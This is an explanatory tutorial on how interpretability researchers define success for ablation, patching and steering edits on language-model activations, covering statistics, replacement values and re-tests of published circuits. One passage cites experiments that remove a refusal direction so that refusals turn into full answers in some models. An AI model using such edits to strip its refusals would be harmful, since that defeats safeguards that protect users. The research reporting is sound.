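# Defining success criteria for interventions on model internals

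## What an intervention on a model's internals is

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and scores every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it computes. As the model processes a text, it also produces many temporary values, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour through these internal values, and one of their main tools is the intervention, or edit. They change some activations partway through a run without changing the weights, let the computation finish and look at the output.

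Researchers edit a model's activations because observation alone rarely shows which of them affect the output. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, may predict quite well whether a statement is true. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such a result only as marking a candidate location, since information can be present in the activations without affecting what the model does next. Changing the activations and observing the output tests for that effect. But the test needs something to compare the output with, and finding a suitable comparison is harder than making the edit.

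### From text to scores

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and gives each token a number. Pythia-70M, a small open model, has 50,304 tokens. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used it in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* to trace how a network handles singular and plural. They point out that its token numbers don't reflect grammar. For example, "grab" is number 10,013 and "grabs" is number 42,562, and nothing marks the second as the first plus an ending. The model has to learn any link between the two forms during training.

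Each token number picks out a vector, a list of 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, which then passes through a stack of layers (six in this model). Every layer computes two contributions and adds them on:

r(new) = r(old) + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the residual stream, and each token in the text has its own. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on a single token's stream. Only attention moves information between streams, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, it takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from that token and earlier ones. An "activation" is any of these intermediate values, either the stream itself or a contribution to it.

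After the last layer the model compares the final token's stream with a stored vector for each entry in the vocabulary. The result of each comparison is that entry's logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities, and because the total is the same for every token it cancels when one takes a ratio:

logit("are") − logit("is") = ln [ P("are") / P("is") ]

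The left-hand side is the logit difference. When it is zero, the two verbs are equally likely, and when it is 2, "are" is about seven times as likely as "is". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, recommends the logit difference over the raw probability of one token because it isolates the choice under study. An edit that makes all verbs less likely would lower P("are") even if it didn't change the choice between singular and plural.

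The running example here is the choice between "are" and "is" after "The keys near the cabinet". A model should prefer "are", because the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer noun, the distractor. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) uses the same setup, in which the verb should depend on the subject's number and not on the distractor's. To get this right, the model has to encode the plural in the stream for "keys", and attention has to carry that information to the stream for "cabinet", where the model produces the next word. Solinsky and Pakhomov found two such routes in Pythia-70M, one directly from the subject to the final token and the other through the token just after the subject. The edit we want would change the encoded number of "keys" from plural to singular without changing the text.

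### Features and how a sparse autoencoder proposes them

To edit a noun's grammatical number inside a model, researchers must first find where the model represents it. Single units are usually a poor place to look because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that seem to represent some property of the text. A feature's value on a token is how far the token's activation extends along that direction.

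A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for such directions without being told what to look for. It takes an activation h and tries to rebuild it as a sum of directions d from a large dictionary,

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

where b is a constant vector and nearly all of the values z must be zero. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, use dictionaries with four times as many directions as the activation has dimensions, and let at most 64 of them be active on a token. Without the limit there would be endless equally good ways to split up the same activation. With it, the autoencoder has to reuse directions that recur across many texts, and the hope is that these correspond to something a person can name.

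Researchers name the features afterwards. Solinsky and Pakhomov collected each feature's values on singular and on plural nouns and kept the features whose two ranges barely overlapped. In Pythia-70M, they found several plural features that respond to different kinds of words. One is strongest on words for people and organisations ("workers", "children", "firms"), another on objects such as "lamps" and "wires", and a third on a mixture of art and religion that includes "poems" and "saints". In the much larger Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, a single plural feature dominated.

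Zhao calls the output of a sparse autoencoder a feature proposal, and this caution is justified. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much removing each one hurt the model's performance. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run. They traced this mismatch to a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in the activations and that each run builds from different parts. So a feature can strongly affect the output and still depend on the autoencoder's random starting point.

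### Ablation, patching and steering

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and token, d is the feature's unit-length direction, z(h) is the feature's value there, and h′ is the activation after the edit. Most edits in the literature change only the component of h along d. They differ in how the researcher sets the new value.

Ablation removes the feature's contribution by replacing its value with a fixed one, c:

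h′ = h + (c − z(h)) d

The simplest choice of c is zero, though zero is not always sensible. If z(h) is the plain projection of h onto d, setting c to zero removes the component of h along d. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes this operation as directional ablation.

Patching, also known as an interchange intervention, takes the new value from a run on another input:

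h′ = h + (z(h*) − z(h)) d

Here h* is the activation at the matching place in the other run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on a destination prompt and overwrites the chosen activations with the saved copies. The researcher can also copy the whole activation, so that h′ is h*. With "The key near the cabinet" as source and "The keys near the cabinet" as destination, the two runs differ in little besides the number of the subject, so the patch can carry over little else. Ablating a whole activation is less selective, because it also disrupts everything else the model uses that activation for.

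Steering adds a multiple of the direction, whatever value the feature had before:

h′ = h + αd

The researcher picks the steering strength α, usually by trying several values. Suppose a plural feature has the value 3 on "keys" and 0.2 on "key". On "keys", ablation to zero changes the value to 0, and patching in the value from "key" changes it to 0.2. Steering with α = −3 also changes it to 0, but on a noun where the feature started at 1, the same steering would change it to −2, which ordinary text may never produce.

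*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives all of these a common definition. It treats the network as a causal model, a set of variables each with a mechanism that computes it from the others. The textbook intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. That does not quite fit the edits above, since a feature is spread over many units and steering keeps the old value and adds to it, so the paper allows any rule that turns an old mechanism into a new one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that the input and the edit together determine every later activation and the output. We can therefore be certain what an edited model does on a given prompt, but not what it should have done.

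### Why the correct result is not given

For the unedited model, the training data supply the correct next token for each passage, and training raises the probability the model gives that token. For example, "The keys near the cabinet" continues with "are", so a model that gives "is" a higher probability has made a mistake.

No passage in the corpus corresponds to the edited state, in which the text contains "keys" but the internal value is singular. Scoring the model by the answer that fits the visible text would count a successful edit as a failure. If the flip works perfectly, the model writes "The keys near the cabinet is", which is an error by the standard of the training data. Some early experiments avoided this problem because their edits were meant to correct the model's errors. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes one on an older type of network, in which researchers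 nudged the activations so that a probe's reading of grammatical number moved towards the truth, and the network's agreement improved. Grammatical correctness could measure success in that experiment, but it cannot do so for an edit intended to make the model treat a plural noun as singular.

One might reply that the right result is obvious all the same, namely "is". But how strongly should the model prefer it? Solinsky and Pakhomov measure a patch by the share of the gap it closes. They score the model's preference for singular verbs, over several hundred verb pairs, on a plural sentence, on its singular twin, and on the plural sentence with one feature set to its value in the twin:

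share = (edited plural − plural) / (singular − plural)

A share of 1 means that the edited run behaves like the twin. On sentences built like the one about the keys, the most effective feature reached 0.63 in Pythia-70M, 0.47 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.33 in Llama-3.1-8B. A share of 0.47 is a success if the claim was that the feature carries some of the information about grammatical number, but not if the claim was that it carries all of it. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that partial results like this are typical, with the patched run landing somewhere between the outputs for the two prompts.

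Delisle and Tan use a yes-or-no rule for success. An edit succeeds if patching from a sentence with the other subject number reverses the model's preference between "is" and "are", and patching from a sentence in which only the distractor differs leaves that preference unchanged. They edited five features at a time, after excluding those that merely rebuild the dominant direction, and varied the strength of the patch. Strength 1 copies the other sentence's values, and strength 2 makes twice that change.

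| Model | Success at strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9% | 49% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 32% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.1% | 4% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.3% | 65% | 79% |

The doubled edit is better in every row by this rule. But it sets the features to values that neither sentence produced, so a researcher who wanted to know what the model does with the values it normally computes would have reason to trust the middle column more. The low rates are also hard to interpret. Qwen's 4% rate could mean that the features are the wrong ones, that the model also stores the subject's number elsewhere, or that the edit worked but was too weak to push the preference past zero.

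With ablation, even the direction of the expected change can be unclear. If one deletes the information that "keys" is plural, one could expect the model either to become unable to choose between the verbs or to choose "is". In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), the expectation was that removing the part of the network that extracts number would make the agreement task impossible. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that removing plural features makes Pythia-70M produce singular verbs. They explain that the model mostly marks plural and treats the absence of a mark as singular, much as English does with nouns. If they are right, ablation should cause a shift to "is", and someone who had expected indecision would have recorded that shift as a failure.

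Subject-verb agreement is an easy case because there are two candidate verbs and a grammar rule determines which is correct. An edit meant to make a model's answers more formal or more cheerful has no single target token. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) evaluates whether a steered answer expresses the target concept better while staying fluent and still following the instruction, which requires someone to decide what counts as better.

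A model does not come with a standard for judging an edit, so researchers compare the edited model with a reference they choose. The reference may be another prompt. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviours inside models, pairs every test item with a fixed counterfactual input, which for our example could be "The key near the cabinet". The reference may also be another model, or the same model under instructions. AxBench, according to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), is a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 targets. Or the reference may be a person's expectation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) steered Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to check that the model's features had the effects the researchers expected.

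## Stating the claim and the result it predicts

Suppose a model's logit difference between "are" and "is" is 3 after "The keys near the cabinet" and −3 after "The key near the cabinet" (invented numbers). A researcher ablates the plural feature on "keys", and the difference falls from 3 to 1.2, so the model still prefers "are". This result supports the claim that the feature contributes to agreement, but not the claim that the model cannot produce "are" without it. The researcher therefore has to state the claim before the run, precisely enough to determine which results would count as success.

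Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, borrow the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity that would answer a question if one could compute it exactly. "What does this feature do?" has no estimand, but "How far does ablating it lower the logit difference, on average over these sentences?" has one. They also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the experiments behind them. Their count depends on how they interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results. Loose wording is still harmful because it lets a researcher see the output before choosing what to compare it with.

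### Five claims about one feature

Researchers make at least five different claims about features like the plural one. In the table, "difference" means the logit difference between "are" and "is".

| Claim | Predicted result | Reference | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs the feature to produce a plural verb | Ablating it on "keys" lowers the difference well below 3 | The unedited model on the same sentence | The difference stays near 3 |
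| The feature is enough to produce a plural verb | Giving "key" the plural value raises the difference from −3 towards 3 | The unedited model on "The keys near the cabinet" | The difference stays near −3 |
| The feature holds the number that the model ordinarily uses | Swapping its value between the two sentences swaps their verbs, for many nouns and verbs | The unedited model on the other sentence | The swap works for one verb pair only, or only at values that ordinary text never produces |
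| Editing the feature is a useful way to control the model | Steering produces the requested verb form in fluent text | The same model with a written instruction | The instruction works as well and does less damage |
| Removing the feature removes the ability to make verbs agree | The difference is near 0 after both sentences, even with worked examples in the prompt | Chance, or a model that never learned agreement | Singular subjects still get the right verb, or the examples restore agreement |

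*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the usual definitions behind the top two rows. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The usual test of sufficiency is weaker than this definition. When a researcher patches the plural value into "The key near the cabinet", the rest of the network is still running. A flip to "are" therefore shows only that the feature is sufficient given everything else the model computes from that sentence.

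Both claims also need a scope. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that affects the verb only when other words separate the verb from its subject. That feature might be necessary after "The keys near the cabinet" but not after "The keys". They also warn against testing a single verb pair, since an edit that changes "is" and "are" may be acting on tense, so their own measure averages over many pairs.

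The claim about ordinary use is harder to support. In Pythia-70M, only some of the features that mark plural nouns affect the verb, so showing that a feature tracks number is not enough. Successful steering is not enough either. Joshi and colleagues treat it as evidence of a control handle, which may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally take. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions behind a patching result: that the chosen components cover all the causal routes, that the patch does not activate a dormant circuit, and that the score reflects the property in question. A separate test is needed to show whether later computation uses the edited value as it would use a natural one.

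A claim about control can survive all of these doubts. If steering reliably produces the verb form someone wants, it doesn't matter to that person whether the model normally uses the same direction. But a claim about control has to be tested against other ways of controlling the output, such as prompting. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, scored edits on whether the intended topic appeared in the text and whether the text stayed coherent, and found that the edits often did worse than simple prompting. That result counts against the edits' usefulness but has little bearing on whether the edited features are real parts of the model's computation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) therefore grades the evidence for each claim separately instead of giving a paper an overall grade.

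Lost abilities are easy to misdiagnose. If ablation makes the model write "is" after every subject, it would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. That is the same as chance, but the model is not guessing, since the logit difference is −3 throughout. Scoring singular and plural subjects separately would reveal this. Even a model that scores at chance on both may recover the ability with a few examples in the prompt, in which case the edit blocked the ability without removing it.

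In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were prominent when Gemma-2-9B solved mathematics problems in English and absent when it failed the same problems in Thai, Korean or Vietnamese. Suppressing these features lowered English accuracy from 56.9% to between 50.2% and 54.0%, depending on which language was used to select them. Suppressing random features lowered it to about 55%. The model still solved at least half the problems, so suppressing the selected features doesn't remove its mathematical reasoning, though they may contribute to it.

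### When a feature is enough but not needed

Suppose that two features, A and B, both mark "keys" as plural, and a later layer gives "are" its full advantage if either is present.

| Features present | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 3 |
| Neither | −3 |

Ablating A changes nothing, so A is not necessary. Adding A to "key" moves the difference from −3 to 3, so A is sufficient. A researcher who only ablated features one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B plays a role in agreement, although removing them together flips the verb. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example from philosophy in which two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so taking away one throw makes no difference. If the later layer instead requires both features, ablating either one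 flips the verb, and adding either one alone does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the two arrangements as OR and AND gates and point out that a restoring patch finds the inputs of an OR gate, while a disrupting patch finds those of an AND gate.

The alternative cause may also be in the text. In "These keys near the cabinet", the word "these" marks the subject as plural, and a model could still use it after an ablation on "keys". *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) excluded such cues by training a two-layer model on templated sentences where the subject's number was available only through attention. Masking just the attention link from subject to verb cut accuracy to about 0.50 in three training runs. Natural English often has duplicate cues, so the result there is unlikely to be as clear.

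Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated fully redundant components acting at the same time in a large language model, and that effects usually add up, so each component has some measurable share. Backup components, which do little until an ablation disables another component and then take over part of its work, are better documented. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution. In the opening example, a feature that contributes the full gap of 6 would then seem to contribute only 1.8, which matches the fall from 3 to 1.2.

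Foo and Lee (2026) may have observed this kind of compensation in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. They scored how strongly a model's first word leaned towards refusing a request. Removing a direction at layer 8 alone changed the score by −0.10, while removing the fitted directions at layers 8 to 15 together changed it by −6.01. Later layers may have compensated for the single edit. But layer 15 has a large effect by itself, as Foo and Lee note, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compensation.

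Restoration and removal tests can give conflicting results. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) restored a skill in 19 of 32 cases by transplanting activations, but ablating the coordinates from which a probe could best read that skill left its accuracy unchanged in all 32. The ablation covered at most 256 coordinates, so the skill may have survived in the others. Without the ablation, a reader could easily have taken the transplants as proof that the model depends on those coordinates.

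Mueller advises both ablating a component where it is active and injecting it where it is not, and counting it as a cause if either works. *Many Are My Names* (2026) relies on steering alone because ablation understates the effect of features that share a function. The paper acknowledges the drawback that steering produces an off-distribution activation at a strength set by convention. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) ran paired tests on features shared between a model's answer and its written reasoning. Ablating them lowered the answer's probability, and patching in only those features recovered 1.05 times the original effect on average. That result passes a test of sufficiency, but for a claim about ordinary computation the target is 1. The overshoot suggests that the patch also removed something that normally suppresses the answer, which is the paper's own explanation.

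Researchers disagree somewhat over whether ablation can establish necessity. Joshi and colleagues place necessity on a higher rung than average effects because it concerns what would have happened on one particular input. Mueller regards such counterfactuals as easy to obtain in a neural network, since the researcher controls the whole computation and can run the same input again. Mueller seems right about the rerun, but that leaves open what stays fixed during it, which Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify. If backup components can respond to the ablation, the test shows whether the model needs the feature. If the researcher freezes them at their unedited values, it shows how much the feature was contributing before the ablation.

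### Fixing the pass mark before the run

Take the claim that a feature holds the subject's number. A researcher might write down the following pass mark before running the test, with hypothetical values throughout:

- Patching the feature from the singular twin flips the verb in at least half of 200 plural sentences.
- A control edit, patching from a sentence in which only the distractor's number differs, flips at most 5%.
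- The model's loss on unrelated text rises by at most 2%.
- The layer and strength come from other sentences, and stay fixed during the test.

As Mueller observes, any threshold for effect size is partly arbitrary. It also turns a continuous quantity into a yes or no. In Pythia-1B, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) replaced one contribution of attention at the subject with its mean. The agreement gap fell from 3.48 to 3.43, about 1.5%, and the paper left that contribution out of its circuit. Leaving out one small effect is sensible, but a researcher who dismissed forty of them separately could miss most of the behaviour.

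The score must also measure what the claim is about. In Foo and Lee's experiments, edits moved the first-word score by similar amounts in four models, between 5.6 and 7.7 points, but the share of refusals that turned into full answers was 75%, 49%, 10% and 0%. Foo and Lee fixed the word lists behind the score before making any edit, which prevented them from choosing convenient words later. However, they set their threshold for a large effect at half of the first effect they measured. They call this threshold descriptive, and it could not serve as a pass mark because the first effect was bound to exceed it.

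Control edits can also change the conclusion. When Song and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B on Vietnamese problems, their selected features raised accuracy from 48.2% to 51.8%, but a random set of the same size raised it to 52.3%. The selected features beat the random ones in Thai and Korean, so the method may work in some languages, but the Vietnamese gain alone doesn't support the choice of features.

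The success criterion should also state how severe the edits are. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* compared a small image classifier with a compressed version while swapping internal values between inputs. The two agreed in 99% of trials when each value was swapped with probability 0.1, but in only 69% when the probability was 0.5. Whether a claim that the compressed version "behaves the same under intervention" passes would therefore depend on the swap probability, which the claim doesn't specify.

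### How many prompts the test needs

As an illustration, suppose the edit flips the verb in 120 of 200 test sentences. The success rate p is 60%, and the usual approximate 95% interval for n sentences is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.60 ± 1.96 √(0.60 × 0.40/200) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.07

The interval runs from about 53% to 67%. The edit therefore clears a pass mark of 50%, but the test cannot show that it clears 55%. Halving the margin would take four times as many sentences. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* also gives a more cautious formula that holds for any score between 0 and 1. For a margin of ε at 95% confidence it requires

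n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2ε²)

which comes to 738 sentences for a margin of 5 points.

Both formulas assume that the sentences are independent. If the 200 sentences came from ten templates, and all the sentences from each template flipped or failed together, the test would give only ten independent results and the margin would be about 30 points. Delisle and Tan estimate their intervals by resampling examples within each template. Their intervals therefore capture variation among words but don't show how the edit would perform on a new template.

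The formulas are also not valid if a researcher checks the result every 50 sentences and stops once it looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides wider intervals that stay valid under repeated checking. With the tighter of its two methods, 357 runs were enough to certify that a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 recovers at least 95% of a behaviour. With the simpler method, 2,000 runs were not enough.

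### Choosing the best of many settings

An edit has a layer and a strength, and both need tuning. Bhalla and colleagues note that the best strength differs between methods and models. The danger comes from tuning on the test sentences. Suppose that every setting has a true success rate of 50%, that the researcher tries each on 200 sentences, and that only the best score appears in the paper. If the scores vary independently, chance alone gives roughly these results:

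| Settings tried | Expected best score | Chance that at least one reaches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 55% | 3% |
| 60 (12 layers, 5 strengths) | 58% | 16% |
| 200 (20 layers, 10 strengths) | 60% | 43% |

With 50 sentences per setting instead of 200, the best of 60 would average about 66%. Neighbouring layers and strengths tend to succeed on the same sentences, so the inflation is usually smaller in practice than in the table. Still, the winning setting would fall back to around 50% on new sentences.

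One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among all the settings. For 60 settings, each interval needs 99.92% confidence instead of 95%. For 120 flips in 200, or 60%, the margin of error then grows from 7 percentage points to nearly 12, and the interval, 48% to 72%, now includes 50%.

The other remedy is to choose on separate data. Delisle and Tan used up to 512 examples for calibration, 2,048 for selecting features, 1,024 for validation and 4,096 for the test, with different templates and words in each set. The words need to differ because a feature chosen for working on "keys" would otherwise get credit for working on "keys" again. They also kept only pairs where the unedited model preferred the right verb in both sentences, because a flip means little if the model was already wrong. A researcher who picks one layer and one strength this way can test that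 single setting on 200 new sentences, and the margin is again 7 points.

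## Choosing what replaces an ablated value

An ablation has to replace the original value with another one, because the later layers need a number as input. They process the replacement like any other activation, so two researchers who ablate the same feature can reach opposite conclusions because they chose different replacement values.

In the running example, the plural feature has the value 3 on "keys" and 0.2 on "key", and the logit difference between "are" and "is" is 3 after the plural sentence and −3 after the singular one. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the difference rises in a straight line with the feature's value. Five common replacements on "keys" would then give these results:

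| Replacement | New value | Logit difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3.4 | What happens if the feature contributes nothing? |
| Mean over equal numbers of singular and plural sentences | 1.6 | 0 | What happens if the feature no longer varies between sentences? |
| Value resampled from the singular sentence | 0.2 | −3 | What happens if the subject's number differs and little else does? |
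| Old value plus random noise | Scattered around 3 | Scattered around 3 | How much inaccuracy can the later layers tolerate? |
| Constant with the lowest expected loss | 1.6 | 0 | How well could the model do without information from this feature? |

A researcher who predicted that the model would become undecided would call the ablation a success with the mean and a failure with zero.

### Zero, the mean and resampling

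Zero is the easiest value to use, but it has no special meaning in the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary for this reason and repeats its main experiments with the mean value. The problem is clearest for an attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer. A head's output may stay close to a non-zero vector on every text, and the later layers were trained with that vector present. Zeroing the head removes both the vector and whatever the head computed about the particular text.

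For a sparse-autoencoder feature, zero is a more natural choice, because training forces most features to be zero on most tokens. But zero still isn't neutral if the model treats the absence of a plural mark as singular, as Solinsky and Pakhomov found.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean ablation and resampling instead delete what varies across the chosen prompts and keep what is constant. If every prompt calls for a verb, the information that a verb comes next survives, and the test can isolate the choice of verb. But the result depends on the mix of prompts. If nine sentences in ten had plural subjects, the mean would be 2.72, the logit difference would fall only from 3 to 2.4, and the feature would look nearly irrelevant. If every subject were plural, the ablation would have no effect.

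The advantage of resampling is that the model computed the new value on some input, but the value also carries information about that input. A value from "key" removes the evidence for "are" and supplies evidence for "is", so either could cause a wrong verb.

### Added noise

Resampling works best with matched prompts, which can be hard to write. An influential 2022 study of how GPT models recall facts avoided them by adding random noise to the input vectors of the words that name the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower". It then restored individual activations to find which ones brought back the answer "Paris".

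Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping in another landmark, "The Colosseum". With noise, the middle layers of GPT-2 XL showed a clear peak of importance, two to five times as high as with the swap. On some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak, so noise doesn't always exaggerate importance.

Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise does damage comes from another task, indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain heads copy the correct name to the output. On ordinary prompts, these heads place 0.58 of their attention on that name, but under noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer the choice of name. This recovered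 the whole logit difference after a name swap (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism they were trying to study as well as hiding the names, though they call this evidence tentative.

The amount of noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise, the model can still answer correctly. They reported in 2024 that researchers had largely stopped using the noise method.

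### The constant with the lowest expected loss

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson proposed calculating the replacement value. They wanted to measure how well the model could have done on a task without any information from a component A, so they separated two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information A's value contained about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or may clash with the rest of the activations. Only deletion measures how much the model relied on A.

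Optimal ablation sets A to the constant a that minimises the average loss over the task's prompts x:

a\* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(x, A = a), M(x) ) ]

M(x) is the unedited model's prediction, M(x, A = a) is the prediction with A held at a, and L measures the difference between them. No formula gives a\* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

The constant a\* minimizes g(a), the average loss when a replaces the ablated value. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can have a lower expected loss than a\*, because its expected loss is an average of g over the values it uses, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum. Since none of these replacements gives the model any information about the input, any extra loss from using zero, the mean or random resampling instead of a\* must come from spoofing. The proof doesn't cover patching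 from a matched twin such as "The key near the cabinet", because that replacement depends on the input.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2, the loss under optimal ablation for the median component was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. If this is typical, most of the loss measured in older ablation studies came from spoofing.

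Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may not remove all spoofing, since every available value might give the model some information. The constant also depends on the prompts, just as the mean does. If all the sentences have plural subjects, the best constant is a plural value, and the feature again looks useless. Optimal ablation also doesn't suit a researcher who wants to know what the model does with a singular value, because it inserts whichever constant does the least harm.

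### Scoring the result

Patching studies usually put the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, then on the corrupted prompt with an activation restored from the clean run:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference, and the formula has the same form as the share that Solinsky and Pakhomov report. It contains a trap. Suppose the clean difference is x and the corrupted difference is −x, as with our two sentences, where x is 3. Now replace the patch with an edit that sets every logit to zero. The patched difference is 0, and

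recovery = (0 − (−x)) / (x − (−x)) = x / 2x = 50%

The edit scores 50% even though it has destroyed the model's output. Less drastic damage also raises the score, because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer and almost any disruption weakens that preference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the scores of the two answers separately. Another remedy is to use a corrupted prompt for which the model prefers neither answer. If "The sheep near the cabinet" gave a difference near 0, wiping out the logits would score 0%. A rule that requires the preferred verb to flip, like Delisle and Tan's, also avoids the problem, since wiping out the logits only produces a tie.

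The logit difference is one of several possible measures. The table shows an edit that adds 2 to this difference at each of three starting points, assuming that "are" and "is" are the only candidates.

| Logit difference | Change in P("are") | Change in log P("are") | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −3 | +4 points | +1.96 | None |
| −1 to 1 | +46 points | +1.00 | Wrong to right |
| 3 to 5 | +4 points | +0.04 | None |

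A component's output is a vector added to the residual stream, so its effect on the logit difference is roughly the same whatever the other components have done. The same effect changes probability most when the answer's probability is near 50%. Log probability barely changes with further improvement once the answer is already likely, and accuracy changes only when an edit crosses the decision threshold.

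Probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 has such a head in layer 11, which works against the right name in indirect object identification. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was about −0.027 or lower. This head's effect on probability was −0.022, so it was missed, but the logit difference detected it easily.

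Heads that hurt performance on the task complicate any measure of recovery. A researcher who finds half of the helpful heads and leaves out the harmful ones may recover 100% of the logit difference and conclude that the account is complete. Comparing the model's whole output distribution before and after the edit would reveal the mismatch, but it would also pick up many changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda compute several measures and trust the logit difference most when they disagree. They consider accuracy suitable for a final check but too coarse for a search.

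### Re-tests of published circuits

The choice of replacement matters most when a researcher replaces nearly every value in the model. A circuit is a set of components that supposedly carries out a task, and researchers usually test it by ablating the rest of the model and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. Miller and colleagues compared seven similar earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then re-tested three of the circuits.

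The original test of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their means, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Resampling lowered the score, as did ablating at every token instead of only at the positions the circuit leaves out. Computing the means from more prompts raised it. The circuit's description also lists connections between heads, so Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads. The typical score then rose well above 100%, so the logit difference in favor of the right name was larger in the isolated circuit than in the full model.

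The result also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating the percentage. For example, if the full model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 2 and 2 (invented numbers), averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 125%. The original study averaged first, which also produced the lower figure on its data. On a few individual prompts, recovery reached tens of thousands of percent.

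The
choice of replacement value has its largest effect on the sports-facts circuit. Pythia-2.8B can complete "Phil Simms plays the sport of" with "football", and the score is how often the right sport beats the other two candidates. When Miller and colleagues used values resampled from a prompt about another athlete instead of the mean, the score fell to 0%. This is below the 33% expected from guessing because the other athlete always played a different sport, and the resampled activations carried that information into the run. The result shows that the parts outside the circuit could override it when they held contrary information. It doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to list every component involved.

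Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer whose weights other researchers had compiled from a known program. The program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. An earlier study had scored three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation answer even though the methods used resampling, and all three had seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the methods and the reference answer, all three scored perfectly.

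### What later studies found

Studies since 2025 suggest that the choice of replacement value affects results much less when researchers ablate a few components than when they ablate all but a few. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both tests on the same components of a model built like GPT-2.

| Replacement | Prediction changes when the components are removed | Prediction survives when only they are kept |
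|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

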